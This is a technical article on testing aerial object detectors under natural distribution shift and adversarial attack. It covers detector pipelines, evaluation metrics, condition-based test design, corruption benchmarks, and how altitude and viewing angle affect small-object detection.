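# Natural distribution shift and adversarial attack in aerial object detection

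## What an overhead detector does and how its inputs can change

An overhead detector, or aerial detector, is a computer vision model that takes an image from a drone, an aircraft or a satellite and draws a labelled box with a confidence score around each vehicle, person, ship or building it finds. Transport agencies use these detectors to measure traffic, relief agencies to map damage after floods and earthquakes, and rescue teams to search forests and open water. Ecologists use them to count animals, and armies and border forces use them to watch for people and vehicles.

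A detector's accuracy depends on how closely its input images resemble its training data. Haze, low sun, snow or a change of altitude can lower accuracy. People on the ground can also lower it deliberately, for instance by fixing a printed pattern to the roof of a car.

### From an image to a list of findings

Most current detectors are neural networks with three parts, which *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) describes for drones. The backbone converts the image into feature maps, grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes at several resolutions. The neck merges these grids to combine fine detail with wider context. The head computes boxes and classes from the merged grids. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), compute boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such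 as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions likely to hold an object and then classify and adjust them, which takes more computing.

Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write a detector's output as a set of triples, f(x) = {(b, c, s)}, where x is the image, b a box, c a class and s a confidence score. Some detectors also give an objectness score, the confidence that a box contains any object. According to the survey, if the early stage of a staged detector puts no candidate box on an object, improving the later stage cannot recover that object.

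A detector's raw output is much longer than its final list of objects. The dense head of YOLO26 (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026) produces 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image. Most fall on empty ground and score close to zero, but several usually land on the same car because heavily overlapping boxes contain almost the same pixels. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. In the common greedy version, which *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes, the algorithm accepts the highest-scoring box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A confidence threshold removes low-scoring boxes, often before NMS to save time. The boxes that remain after both steps go to an analyst or another program.

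NMS is less reliable in crowded scenes because its overlap limit must be low enough to remove duplicates but high enough to keep neighbouring objects. For example, two coaches, each 12 m by 2.5 m, might be parked side by side at 45 degrees to the image edges, with 3 m between their centre lines. The coaches do not touch, but the upright boxes around them share 46% of their combined area, so an NMS limit of 45% would delete one correct detection. Rotated boxes avoid this problem by following each vehicle's long axis. Jocher and colleagues name aerial imagery as one of the reasons researchers developed them.

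YOLO26 can also run without NMS, using a second head that learns to output one box per object and returns at most 300 boxes per image. That limit is ample for street photographs but too low for some overhead images. The aerial dataset SODA-A, for example, averages about 347 objects per image, according to counts listed by Ye and Kyrkou. Operators who cut large images into tiles before detection will rarely reach the limit, but those who feed in whole scenes could lose objects.

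### Scoring the findings

A detector is scored by comparing its predicted boxes with the true boxes, which people have drawn on the test images. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where a predicted box and a true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The same position error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but places it 4 pixels too far along a car's length. If the car measures 20 by 10 pixels, the boxes share 160 pixels and together cover 240, so the IoU is 0.67, which passes the usual cut-off of 0.5. If the car measures 10 by 5 pixels, the boxes share 30 pixels and together cover 70, so the IoU is 0.43 and the box fails.

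A predicted box is a true positive if its overlap with a real object of the right class reaches the cut-off. Any other box is a false positive, including a second box on the same object. A real object without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines precision as the share of predicted boxes that are correct and recall as the share of real objects that the detector finds.

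In this example, a detector outputs five boxes for an image with four cars. In each row, the last two columns give the precision and recall when the threshold is just low enough to keep that row's box and the boxes above it.

| Score | What the box contains | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | car | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | air-conditioning unit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
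| 0.60 | car | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | rubbish bin | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.85, every detection is correct, but the detector misses two of the four cars. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds three cars and adds one false alarm. The detector draws no box around the fourth car, so no threshold can recover it.

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. It is the average, over recall from 0 to 1, of the highest precision available at each level of recall or beyond. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a remote-sensing benchmark, writes this as an integral. In the example, the highest precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. This is AP50 because the IoU cut-off was 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. If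 buses had an AP of 0.41, mAP for cars and buses would be 0.55.

Published mAP figures follow two conventions, and confusing them leads to bad comparisons. Some authors fix the IoU cut-off at 0.5. Others follow COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and average over ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, as *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains. For one YOLO26 model on the drone dataset VisDrone, Ye and Kyrkou report 47.8% by the first convention and 29.4% by the second.

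AP sums over all confidence thresholds, but a deployed detector runs at only one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore argues that AP is useful for comparing algorithms but gives limited information about a particular configuration. Users need to know precision and recall at the threshold in use, and the right threshold depends on the harm each kind of error can do. In search and rescue, a false alarm sends a team to inspect a rock, wasting fuel and daylight. A miss can lead to a death, since the team may mark the sector as searched and not come back. In military surveillance, a miss can let an armed vehicle through. A false alarm may waste only an analyst's time, but it can lead to civilian deaths if a commander acts on it without a second source.

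### What changes when the camera is overhead

Satellites, aircraft and small drones produce quite different images. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the length of ground covered by one pixel. A nadir view is taken looking straight down, and an oblique view is taken looking down at an angle. The values below are typical, but some systems fall outside them.

| Platform | GSD | Viewing angle | Revisit time |
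|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | about 30 cm (sharpest commercial) to 10 m (Sentinel-2, free public imagery) | nadir or moderately oblique | daily to every few days, fixed by the orbit |
| Aircraft and large drones | about 10 to 20 cm | nadir for mapping, oblique for surveillance | months or years between mapping flights; continuous while circling |
| Small drones | a few centimetres or less | anything from nadir to nearly level | on demand, within battery life |

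GSD depends on the lens and sensor as well as height, so a higher camera can produce a smaller GSD. In *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a GSD of 15 cm for Gorgon Stare, a US military camera system that covers 10 by 10 km from 7,000 m, and 20 cm for Supervolo, an aircraft flying at 400 m.

Even at a good GSD, the objects are small. In TinyPerson, a dataset of mostly crowded beaches, many people measure between 2 and 20 pixels, where size is the square root of the box area. Networks shrink the image as they process it, and *Small Object Detection Model with Spatial Laplacian Pyramid Attention* (2026) attributes the weak features that detectors extract from small aerial objects to this downsampling. Jocher and colleagues point out that during training, an object smaller than the spacing of the network's finest grid may contain no grid point,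 and many YOLO versions then learn nothing from it. To prevent this, YOLO26 enlarges such boxes during the matching step but keeps the true box as the target.

Orientation, crowding and background also make detection harder. A car in a street photograph has its wheels at the bottom, but seen from above it can point in any direction. Objects cluster in one corner of a scene and leave the rest empty. Some classes are also rare. The Aerial Multi-Vehicle Detection dataset from Cyprus, for example, holds 248,413 cars and 2,002 buses. Ye and Kyrkou note that rooftop machinery and rubbish bins can look much like vehicles.

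In their experiments, the same YOLO26 design reached an AP50, averaged over classes, of 95.7% on the Cyprus images, which drones took looking straight down from 150 to 250 m, and 47.8% on VisDrone, which mixes angles, heights and lighting. Part of that gap comes from VisDrone's harder classes, such as bicycles, but scores also fell for classes found in both datasets, from 98.5% to 84.3% for cars and from 94.2% to 44.6% for trucks. The datasets differ in too many ways to isolate viewing angle as the cause, but the results show that a single headline score is a poor guide for a buyer whose drones will fly differently.

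### Distribution shift

Let x be an image and y the true boxes and classes in it. The detector's training data come from a distribution P(x, y), and the images it is used on come from Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, uses the term in this sense. *Natural* shift is the part caused by altitude, angle, light, season or weather, without anyone trying to cause an error.

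The joint distribution factors in two ways, and each isolates a different change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) tabulates them for text, and the algebra carries over to images:

- **Covariate shift**, a change in appearance: P(x) P(y | x) becomes Q(x) P(y | x). A detector trained on summer images of a car park meets the same car park under thin snow. The cars are still there and a person can still point to them.
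- **Label shift**, a change in which objects occur and how often: P(x | y) P(y) becomes P(x | y) Q(y). A detector trained over suburbs, where cars dominate, moves to a container port full of lorries. Each lorry looks as it did in training, but there are far more of them.

Label shift can sharply reduce precision even when objects look the same. Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars and raises one false alarm per image. Over a city with ten cars per image, it returns nine correct boxes for each false one, a precision of 0.90. Over a desert road with one car in every ten images, it returns 0.9 correct boxes for every ten false ones, and precision falls to 0.08. Search and rescue has a similar problem because its targets are also rare.

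Real changes of place or season seldom fit only one type of shift. Covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) stays fixed, but thick haze breaks that assumption because the same grey pixels may cover a car or bare tarmac, and the best guess depends on how common cars are. Deshmukh and colleagues add contextual shift, a change in scale, layout or surroundings, and count differences in labelling rules as a further cause of shift. If one team labels vans as cars and another does not, measured accuracy drops even though the detector has made no new kind of mistake.

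All of these can vary with geography. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) cites earlier work that names scenery and acquisition conditions as the two primary sources of shift in remote sensing. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) treats geographic, sensor and seasonal variation as common. The three datasets in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) all have a GSD of 12.5 cm, so resolution cannot explain the differences between them. Adapting a detector to the new region still raised AP50 by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone.

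Average accuracy across regions can hide low accuracy in some of them. Koh and colleagues describe data as a mixture of domains, such as regions or years, whose proportions change between training and use. In their satellite example, a model classifies the land use in an image, which is a simpler task than detection. It was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, although its training data included both regions.

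### Errors that someone wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has altered so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's output. Early attacks changed pixel values in a digital file, so the attacker needed access to the image after the camera had taken it. An adversarial patch works without that access. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a pattern that an attacker can print and place anywhere in the camera's view without knowing the scene in advance. Their patch made a classifier report an object of the attacker's choice. Attacks on overhead detectors usually aim to hide objects instead. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, adjust the pattern to lower the highest objectness score in the image and penalise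 colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

How well an attacker can do this depends on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which change to the patch lowers the score fastest. Woo and Lee assume white-box access because it shows the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters.

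Most attackers will never be able to query a military or police detector, but they can build a patch against a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of attacks on one model to work on another. Many overhead detectors start from public YOLO weights, so an attacker can download a plausible substitute for free.

Natural shift and attack differ in whether someone chooses the conditions to defeat the detector. Weather, season and flight plan vary without that intent, so the expected error is an average over conditions, weighted by their probability under Q. An attacker chooses among the available conditions, so the relevant figure is the error in the worst of them. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 in clear air and 0.40 in haze, and its route is hazy for 2% of flying hours. Its average recall is 0.94, but someone with no knowledge of machine learning can reduce it to 0.40 for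 their lorry by moving it only on hazy mornings.

Attackers outside the laboratory seem to favour such simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Web pages differ greatly from aerial images, so the study is only suggestive, but someone hiding an object from an overhead detector could cover it with a tarpaulin, put it in the shade of a building, or plan around a satellite pass at a predictable hour. An attacker can also combine methods, for example by putting a patch on a roof and waiting for haze. Testing patches only in clear weather and haze only without patches would not measure the combined effect.

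## Defining the operating conditions and building a test that separates them

Because an average can hide weak spots, a useful test scores the detector separately in each condition. Building one takes five steps:

1. List the conditions of use as factors with a few values each, such as altitude, viewing angle, light and weather.
2. Record the value of every factor for every test image.
3. Divide the images into cells. A cell is one combination of values, for example 200 m, oblique, night and fog.
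4. Report the scores in each cell beside the average.
5. State the worst cell, which an attacker could wait for, and the number of objects in it.

### Recording the conditions

Much of the metadata is already in the drone's logs or can be looked up or calculated from them. Wu, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, note that a drone logs its altitude by GPS or, more accurately, by barometer, and that the weather can be looked up from the time and place of a flight. Time and place also give the height of the sun, and the camera mount's pitch reading gives the viewing angle. Barometric altitude usually needs a correction because it is measured from the take-off point. A drone that logs 100 m while flying over a hill 60 m higher than its take-off point is 40 m above the ground.

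*The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (Du, Qi and colleagues, 2018) labelled conditions this way for UAVDT, a set of 100 drone videos of city traffic with about 80,000 annotated frames.

| Factor | Values in UAVDT |
|---|---|
| Altitude | low (10 to 30 m), medium (30 to 70 m), high (above 70 m) |
| Camera view | front (along the road), side, bird (from above) |
| Weather | daylight, night, fog |

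Daylight, night and fog are values of one factor here, so a foggy night has no separate label. The low-altitude band is also so wide that the same car is three times as long in pixels at 10 m as at 30 m. Some binning is unavoidable. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that combinatorial testing needs a finite set of values for each factor. A tester who keeps the raw altitude can change the bins later.

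Labels in words can mislead more easily than measurements of light in lux or visibility in metres. Du and colleagues describe UAVDT's night scenes as lit by dim street lamps, with hardly any texture, but *All-Day Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2021) calls the same videos well illuminated. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues found a similar problem in the driving dataset BDD100K, where many "rainy" images show only wet roads. Their detector had an AP of 27.8% on clear images and 27.6% on rainy ones, so a reader who trusted the label would conclude that rain does no harm.

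Wu and colleagues broke down the AP of a Faster R-CNN detector on UAVDT by one factor at a time, using a strict IoU threshold of 0.7. Overall AP was 45.6%. By altitude, it was 68.1% for low flights, 49.7% for medium and 18.7% for high. By view, it was 68.0% from the side, 53.3% from the front and 27.1% from above. They left out fog because UAVDT contains too little of it. If the camera pointed straight down on most high flights, the low scores for high altitude and for the view from above may come largely from the same videos. Separating the two effects requires measuring AP for each combination of altitude and view.

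### From 240 cells to 20 tests

A test grid with four altitudes, three angles, four light levels and five kinds of weather has 240 cells. A tester can remove the impossible combinations, but few programmes can fill the rest with test data.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, needs far fewer. It requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor. The four factors here have 95 such pairs, 20 of which combine a light level with a kind of weather. Each test can cover only one of those 20, so the minimum is 20 tests, and 20 carefully chosen tests do cover all 95 pairs.

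Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. Suppose a detector works in fog at night, in fog from 200 m and in darkness from 200 m, but detects nothing in fog at night from 200 m. A pairwise test set can cover each of those pairs in a different test without ever combining all three conditions. The four factors have 248 three-way combinations, and 20 tests can cover at most 80 of them. Covering all 248 takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests.

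Detectors may well be sensitive to such combinations. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes street scenes that differed only in the vehicle's type, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. The detector's output changed between scenes, and in one comparison where only the colours differed, a box changed size. The same paper cites evidence that tests of two-way to four-way combinations find more than 90% of software failures. That figure is a weak guide for detectors, because a faulty combination in ordinary software usually fails every time, whereas a detector might find 60% of cars in one cell and 50% in another. One image per cell is too few to measure that difference, so each of the 20 tests needs hundreds of objects.

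Most testers start from images they already have. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe how to measure the share of two-way, three-way or higher combinations that an existing test set contains, whatever it was built for. A sensible plan is to measure pairwise coverage, fill the gaps, and then add images for the cells that are most common in service and those where several difficulties coincide.

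### Averages, worst cells and margins of error

Average recall depends on the mix of test conditions as well as on the detector. For example, a detector might have a recall of 0.70 in clear daylight and 0.35 in night fog. If 90% of the test objects are in clear daylight and the rest are in night fog, its average recall is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.665. If the objects are split evenly, it is 0.525. A supplier could therefore raise the score by 14 percentage points by choosing easier images. A buyer who knows the recall for each condition can compute the average for their own mix of flights.

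Recall estimates from small cells are imprecise. For a cell of 40 objects with a recall of 0.5, the 95% interval is about ±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or ±0.15, so true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. This formula assumes that the objects are independent, which is rarely true of video. If the 40 boxes are eight cars in five frames each, and the detector either finds a car in all five frames or misses it in all five, the effective sample size is eight and the interval is roughly ±0.35.

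UAVDT has about 840,000 boxes but only about 2,700 different vehicles, or about 310 boxes per vehicle on average. Dividing these vehicles among 240 cells would leave about 11 per cell. An interval of ±0.05 around a recall of 0.5 requires about 385 independent objects per cell, or 92,400 in all.

The lowest recall measured among many small cells also tends to be an underestimate. If all 240 cells had a true recall of 0.70 and held 40 independent objects each, the lowest measured value would typically be about 0.50 by chance. A tester should collect new images for the few lowest-scoring cells and measure recall on those images alone before naming one cell as the weakest.

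In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) scored detectors that search for missing people from drones separately under each condition. They added nine synthetic effects, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, at three strengths to two datasets of real images, and ran three detectors on each. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a rescue team cannot retune a threshold for weather it has not yet encountered. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the lower-altitude dataset, recall was 0.891 on clean images. At the highest strength, it was 0.855 in rain and zero in low light.

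They recommend reporting two other scores beside recall:

- **AP50**, which covers all thresholds. If recall falls and AP50 stays high, a different threshold might recover the objects. In the strongest low light AP50 was at most 0.010, so no threshold would have helped much.
- **Precision**, because some conditions mainly add false alarms. Strong glare from water raised the false positives of a Faster R-CNN on SARD from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 0.967 to 0.513.

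The intervals come from recomputing the score on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the test images, with repeats. With video, a tester should draw whole flights instead, since frames from one flight resemble each other. The bootstrap also fails when a detector finds nobody, because every sample then scores zero and the interval has no width. In that case, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on recall at 3/n for n independent objects, which is 0.9% for the 337 people in the smaller test set.

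### Mean and relative performance under corruption

A corruption benchmark adds synthetic noise, blur, weather or compression to clean images, usually at several strengths. Michaelis and colleagues condensed the results into two numbers. Let P(c, s) be the detector's AP under corruption c at strength s, with N_c corruptions and N_s strengths. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

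mPC = (1 / N_c) Σ_c (1 / N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The tests used 15 corruptions at five strengths. In one experiment, the same Faster R-CNN was trained on ordinary COCO photographs, on copies repainted with the textures of random paintings, and on both together.

| Training images | Clean AP (%) | mPC (%) | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6 |
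| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |

The detector trained only on repainted images has the lowest mPC, which makes it the worst of the three on corrupted images. It also has the highest rPC, because its accuracy on clean images is low and it loses a smaller share of it. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) applies both measures to DOTA-C, a corrupted copy of an aerial dataset, and points out the reverse problem, that a model with a high mPC may still deteriorate faster than its rivals. mPC is more useful for choosing one detector for bad weather, and rPC helps to explain the mPC score.

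*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a third measure, the drop in points from clean to corrupted images. It tested Earth-observation foundation models, which are large networks trained on many overhead images and then adapted to particular tasks. It applied 12 corruptions at five strengths across six tasks. For object detection, it used the overhead dataset DIOR and fitted each model with the same detection head.

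The smaller version of GeoRSCLIP had the smallest drop, 5.47 points, from an mAP of 60.20% to 54.73%, but this was also the lowest score under corruption of the eight models. The larger version of RemoteCLIP dropped 6.21 points but still had the highest score under corruption, 63.99%. Its rPC is 91.2%, slightly above GeoRSCLIP's 90.9%, so the ranking of these two depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the uncorrupted score.

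All these averages give each corruption equal weight, but no operator flies in every condition equally often. They can also hide how much performance drops in the worst condition. SatMAE++, another of the models, lost 5.7 points on average but 16.7 points when the images changed scale, as they do when a drone climbs or descends. Scale was the most damaging corruption for seven of the eight models.

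### Real images, synthetic corruption and simulation

Test images can come from real flights with condition labels, from real images with synthetic effects, or from a simulator that renders the whole scene.

| Source | What the tester controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Real images with condition labels | choice of site, time and flight plan | rare or dangerous weather; a guarantee that only one condition differs |
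| Synthetic corruption | type and strength of one effect, with the same scene and the same true boxes | changes in the scene itself, such as headlights at night or snow on roofs |
| Simulation | altitude, angle, sun, weather and every object | textures, clutter and camera faults that the designers did not model |

Synthetic corruption is easy to produce and isolates one effect, but it starts from a picture taken in good conditions. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks for this and instead varies the real lighting and the camera's settings. Mao, Chen and colleagues add in *COCO-O* that synthesis can hardly change an object's pose or shape and leaves artefacts that real images do not have.

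The strength of an effect is also hard to standardise. In AegisBench, the strongest smoke and the strongest dust lowered image contrast almost equally, yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. "Severity 3" for one effect therefore can't be equated with "severity 3" for another. Expressing strength in physical units, such as loss of exposure or optical depth, at least lets users compare a test level with their own conditions.

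It is still uncertain whether synthetic results predict real ones. Michaelis and colleagues found some connection. Training on both ordinary and repainted images, which raised mPC, also raised AP on real night-time street images, though only from 21.5% to 22.5%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found almost no transfer. After they trained YOLOv11 on mildly darkened images, its recall in the strongest synthetic low light rose from zero to 0.188, but on 300 real night images from drones it found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before. The real images show lit city streets, while the training images show staged rescues in open country, so darkness may not be the only cause. Even so, a good score on synthetic night images is poor evidence that a detector works at night. Synthetic tests are better suited to finding suspect conditions, which a smaller set of real flights can then confirm.

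### Faults that spoil the test

At 30 frames per second, a drone flying at 10 m/s moves 33 cm between frames. If a tester assigns frames to training and test sets at random, nearly every test image has a close copy in the training set, and the detector can score well on cars it has already seen. To prevent this leakage, the tester should split the data by flight or, better, by place. Du and colleagues filmed UAVDT's training and test videos at different locations. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had less information about SARD, because their copy held 5,755 images but the original documentation lists 1,981 frames. They grouped images that shared part of a filename and kept each group on one side of the split. Neighbouring satellite tiles often overlap, so the tester should divide the scenes between the training and test sets before cutting them into tiles.

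**Confounded conditions.** On UAVDT, the detector of Wu and colleagues scored higher at night (52.1%) than by day (45.6%). Darkness is an unlikely cause. Du and colleagues, who saw the same pattern with other detectors, attribute it to the larger number of vehicles and busier backgrounds in the daytime videos. A difference in altitude could produce the same reversal, as in this invented example:

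| | Recall, low flights | Recall, high flights | Share of objects from low flights | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.80 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |

Detection is worse at night at both altitudes but better on average, because the night flights were lower. Comparisons between whole datasets can mislead in the same way, and Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their own cross-dataset tests mix several sources of variation. The best protection is to fly the same site at every altitude and angle on the same day. Where that is impossible, a table of object counts for each combination of conditions will at least show which factors vary together.

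Synthetic tests can confound conditions too. In AegisBench, strong motion blur left YOLOv11 with a recall of 0.478 on SARD and 0.003 on HERIDAL, whose images come from higher flights. The software scales blur to the size of the whole image, so the blur was 16 pixels long on SARD and 100 pixels long on HERIDAL, although most people were a similar size in pixels in both datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore do not attribute the difference in recall to altitude, and they ask testers to report image and target size with any result for blur or rain.

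**Missing labels.** Annotators and detectors often miss the same objects, which can make measured recall too high. Suppose 100 cars stand in fog and the annotators can see 60. The detector finds 45 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. Measured recall is 45/60 = 0.75, but true recall is 50/100 = 0.50, and the five correct detections of unlabeled cars count as false alarms. UAVDT has a related gap at high altitude. Du and colleagues excluded regions where the vehicles were too small to label, so the 18.7% AP for high flights covers only the vehicles that remained.

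Better labels need a source other than the degraded image. A tester can photograph parked cars on a clear pass before the fog arrives, place vehicles at known positions, or label infrared images separately, as Chen, Bin and colleagues (2025) did for the drone dataset ATR-UMOD in *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions*. Synthetic corruption largely avoids the problem because the boxes come from the clean image.

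### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

REOBench and AegisBench both rely on synthetic effects, but other recent benchmarks use real differences between places, times and sensors. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) presents three detection datasets that separate training from test images by climate zone, or by disaster and region. Of the benchmarks in this group, it is the closest to the needs of a relief agency, which must often use a detector in a country its training data did not cover.

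*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner) pairs datasets that differ in period, place, scale, sensor or source. Across 11 tasks, eight foundation models performed about 20% worse on the shifted data, regardless of their size or training method. They were about as robust as general vision models and models trained from labels alone, so a buyer should not assume that pretraining on satellite images protects against shift. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026), which covers five environmental tasks rather than object detection, also found that models generalise poorly to new regions.

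These benchmarks help to choose between models, but they do not cover all the conditions an operator needs to test. REOBench covers only high-resolution optical images. AegisBench applies one effect at a time, whereas a real flood at night combines several. Neither benchmark includes a change from nadir to oblique views.

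## Altitude, object size and viewing angle

A tester can predict part of the effect of altitude and viewing angle from geometry alone. Altitude changes how many pixels an object covers. Viewing angle changes both the number of pixels and which sides of the object face the camera, and resizing the image cannot undo the change in visible sides.

### From altitude to pixels

In the simplest model of a camera, light travels in a straight line from the ground through the centre of the lens to the sensor. A pixel and the patch of ground it records are then the bases of two similar triangles. The height of one triangle is the focal length, and the height of the other is the altitude. For a camera looking straight down at flat ground, this gives

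GSD = H × p / f

where H is the altitude, p the pixel pitch (the distance between neighbouring pixels on the sensor) and f the focal length. With a pixel pitch of 3 micrometres and a 10 mm lens, GSD is 3 cm at 100 m. The table follows a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 m as this camera climbs.

| Altitude | GSD | Car in pixels | Car in cells of an 8-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3 cm | 150 × 60 | 19 × 7.5 |
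| 375 m | 11.25 cm | 40 × 16 | 5 × 2 |
| 1,000 m | 30 cm | 15 × 6 | 1.9 × 0.75 |

At ten times the altitude, the car covers a hundredth of the pixels.

Software often shrinks the image before detection. Reducing a frame from 3,840 to 640 pixels wide multiplies GSD by six, so the car at 100 m drops from 150 pixels to 25 and the car at 375 m drops from 40 to about 7. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) measured this effect on images in which drones are the targets. In one dataset, resizing to 640 × 640 pixels cut the number of medium-sized objects from 808 to 482 and moved the rest into smaller size classes. A test report should state GSD after resizing, because two teams flying the same drone at the same altitude may resize their images very differently.

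### Why detectors miss small objects

The last column of the table matters because a detector makes its predictions on coarse grids. YOLO26's 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640-pixel image come from grids with strides (distances between neighbouring cells) of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, since 80² + 40² + 20² = 8,400. On the finest grid, a 15-pixel car spans about two cells in one direction and less than one in the other. On the coarsest, it fills less than a tenth of a cell, where its features mix with those of the road.

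Some detectors also depend on anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes that the network adjusts to fit objects. During training, the first stage of Faster R-CNN treats an anchor as a positive example if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.7, and as background if its IoU is below 0.3. If the smallest anchor is 32 × 32 pixels and completely surrounds a 15 × 6 pixel car, the IoU is only 90/1,024, or 0.09, so the anchor is labelled background. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that anchors matched so poorly on AI-TOD, an aerial dataset with a mean object size of 12.8 pixels, that each object received fewer than one positive example on average.

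The training images also limit the detector. A detector trained on cars 150 pixels long can learn to recognise windscreens, bonnets and wing mirrors. At 15 pixels these details merge into a small rectangle, and the detector is unlikely to classify it as a car if it never trained on cars that small.

Small boxes are also fragile in scoring. If a predicted square box has the correct side length s but is d pixels off in both directions, then

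IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²)

If a predicted box is off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 0.47 for a 10-pixel box and 0.85 for a 50-pixel box. At the usual threshold of 0.5, only the 50-pixel box passes. To pass, a box can be off by at most about 18% of its side length in each direction, which is 1.8 pixels for the small box and 9 for the large one.

At a GSD of 30 cm, a 2-pixel error is 60 cm on the ground. That would not matter for counting cars, but it could halve the reported score. Testers who only need counts can lower the IoU threshold. At 0.25, the same 10-pixel box can be off by 3.7 pixels and still count as a match. Reporting the score at both thresholds helps to separate objects that the detector missed from those it found but boxed loosely.

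The same fragility disrupts training and non-maximum suppression. A shift of one or two pixels can turn a positive training example into a negative one, and two boxes on the same tiny car may overlap too little for suppression to remove either. Wang and colleagues replaced IoU with a measure based on distance:

NWD = exp(−W / C)

Here W is the straight-line distance between the two boxes when each is written as (centre x, centre y, half width, half height), and C is a constant set to the mean object size in the dataset. A shift of 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically gives an NWD of about 0.80 for a box of any size. Using NWD only to choose training examples raised the AP50 of Faster R-CNN on AI-TOD from 26.5% to 43.8%, a much larger gain than from using it in suppression. That result dates from 2021, and newer detectors handle the same problem in other ways, such as YOLO26's enlarged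 matching boxes.

### What a slanted view changes

The depression angle θ is the angle of the line of sight below the horizontal, so a nadir view has a depression angle of 90°. The distance from camera to target, or slant range, is

R = H / sin θ

At a depression angle of 30°, the range is twice the altitude, so one pixel covers twice as much ground from side to side as it would at nadir. It covers four times as much in the direction the camera is looking, because the line of sight also meets the ground at an oblique angle. The factors in the table apply at the centre of the image.

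| Depression angle | Range ÷ altitude | Ground per pixel, side to side | Ground per pixel, near to far | Ground hidden behind a 10 m wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | × 1 | × 1 | none |
| 60° | 1.15 | × 1.15 | × 1.33 | 6 m |
| 45° | 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 2 | 10 m |
| 30° | 2 | × 2 | × 4 | 17 m |
| 15° | 3.9 | × 3.9 | × 15 | 37 m |

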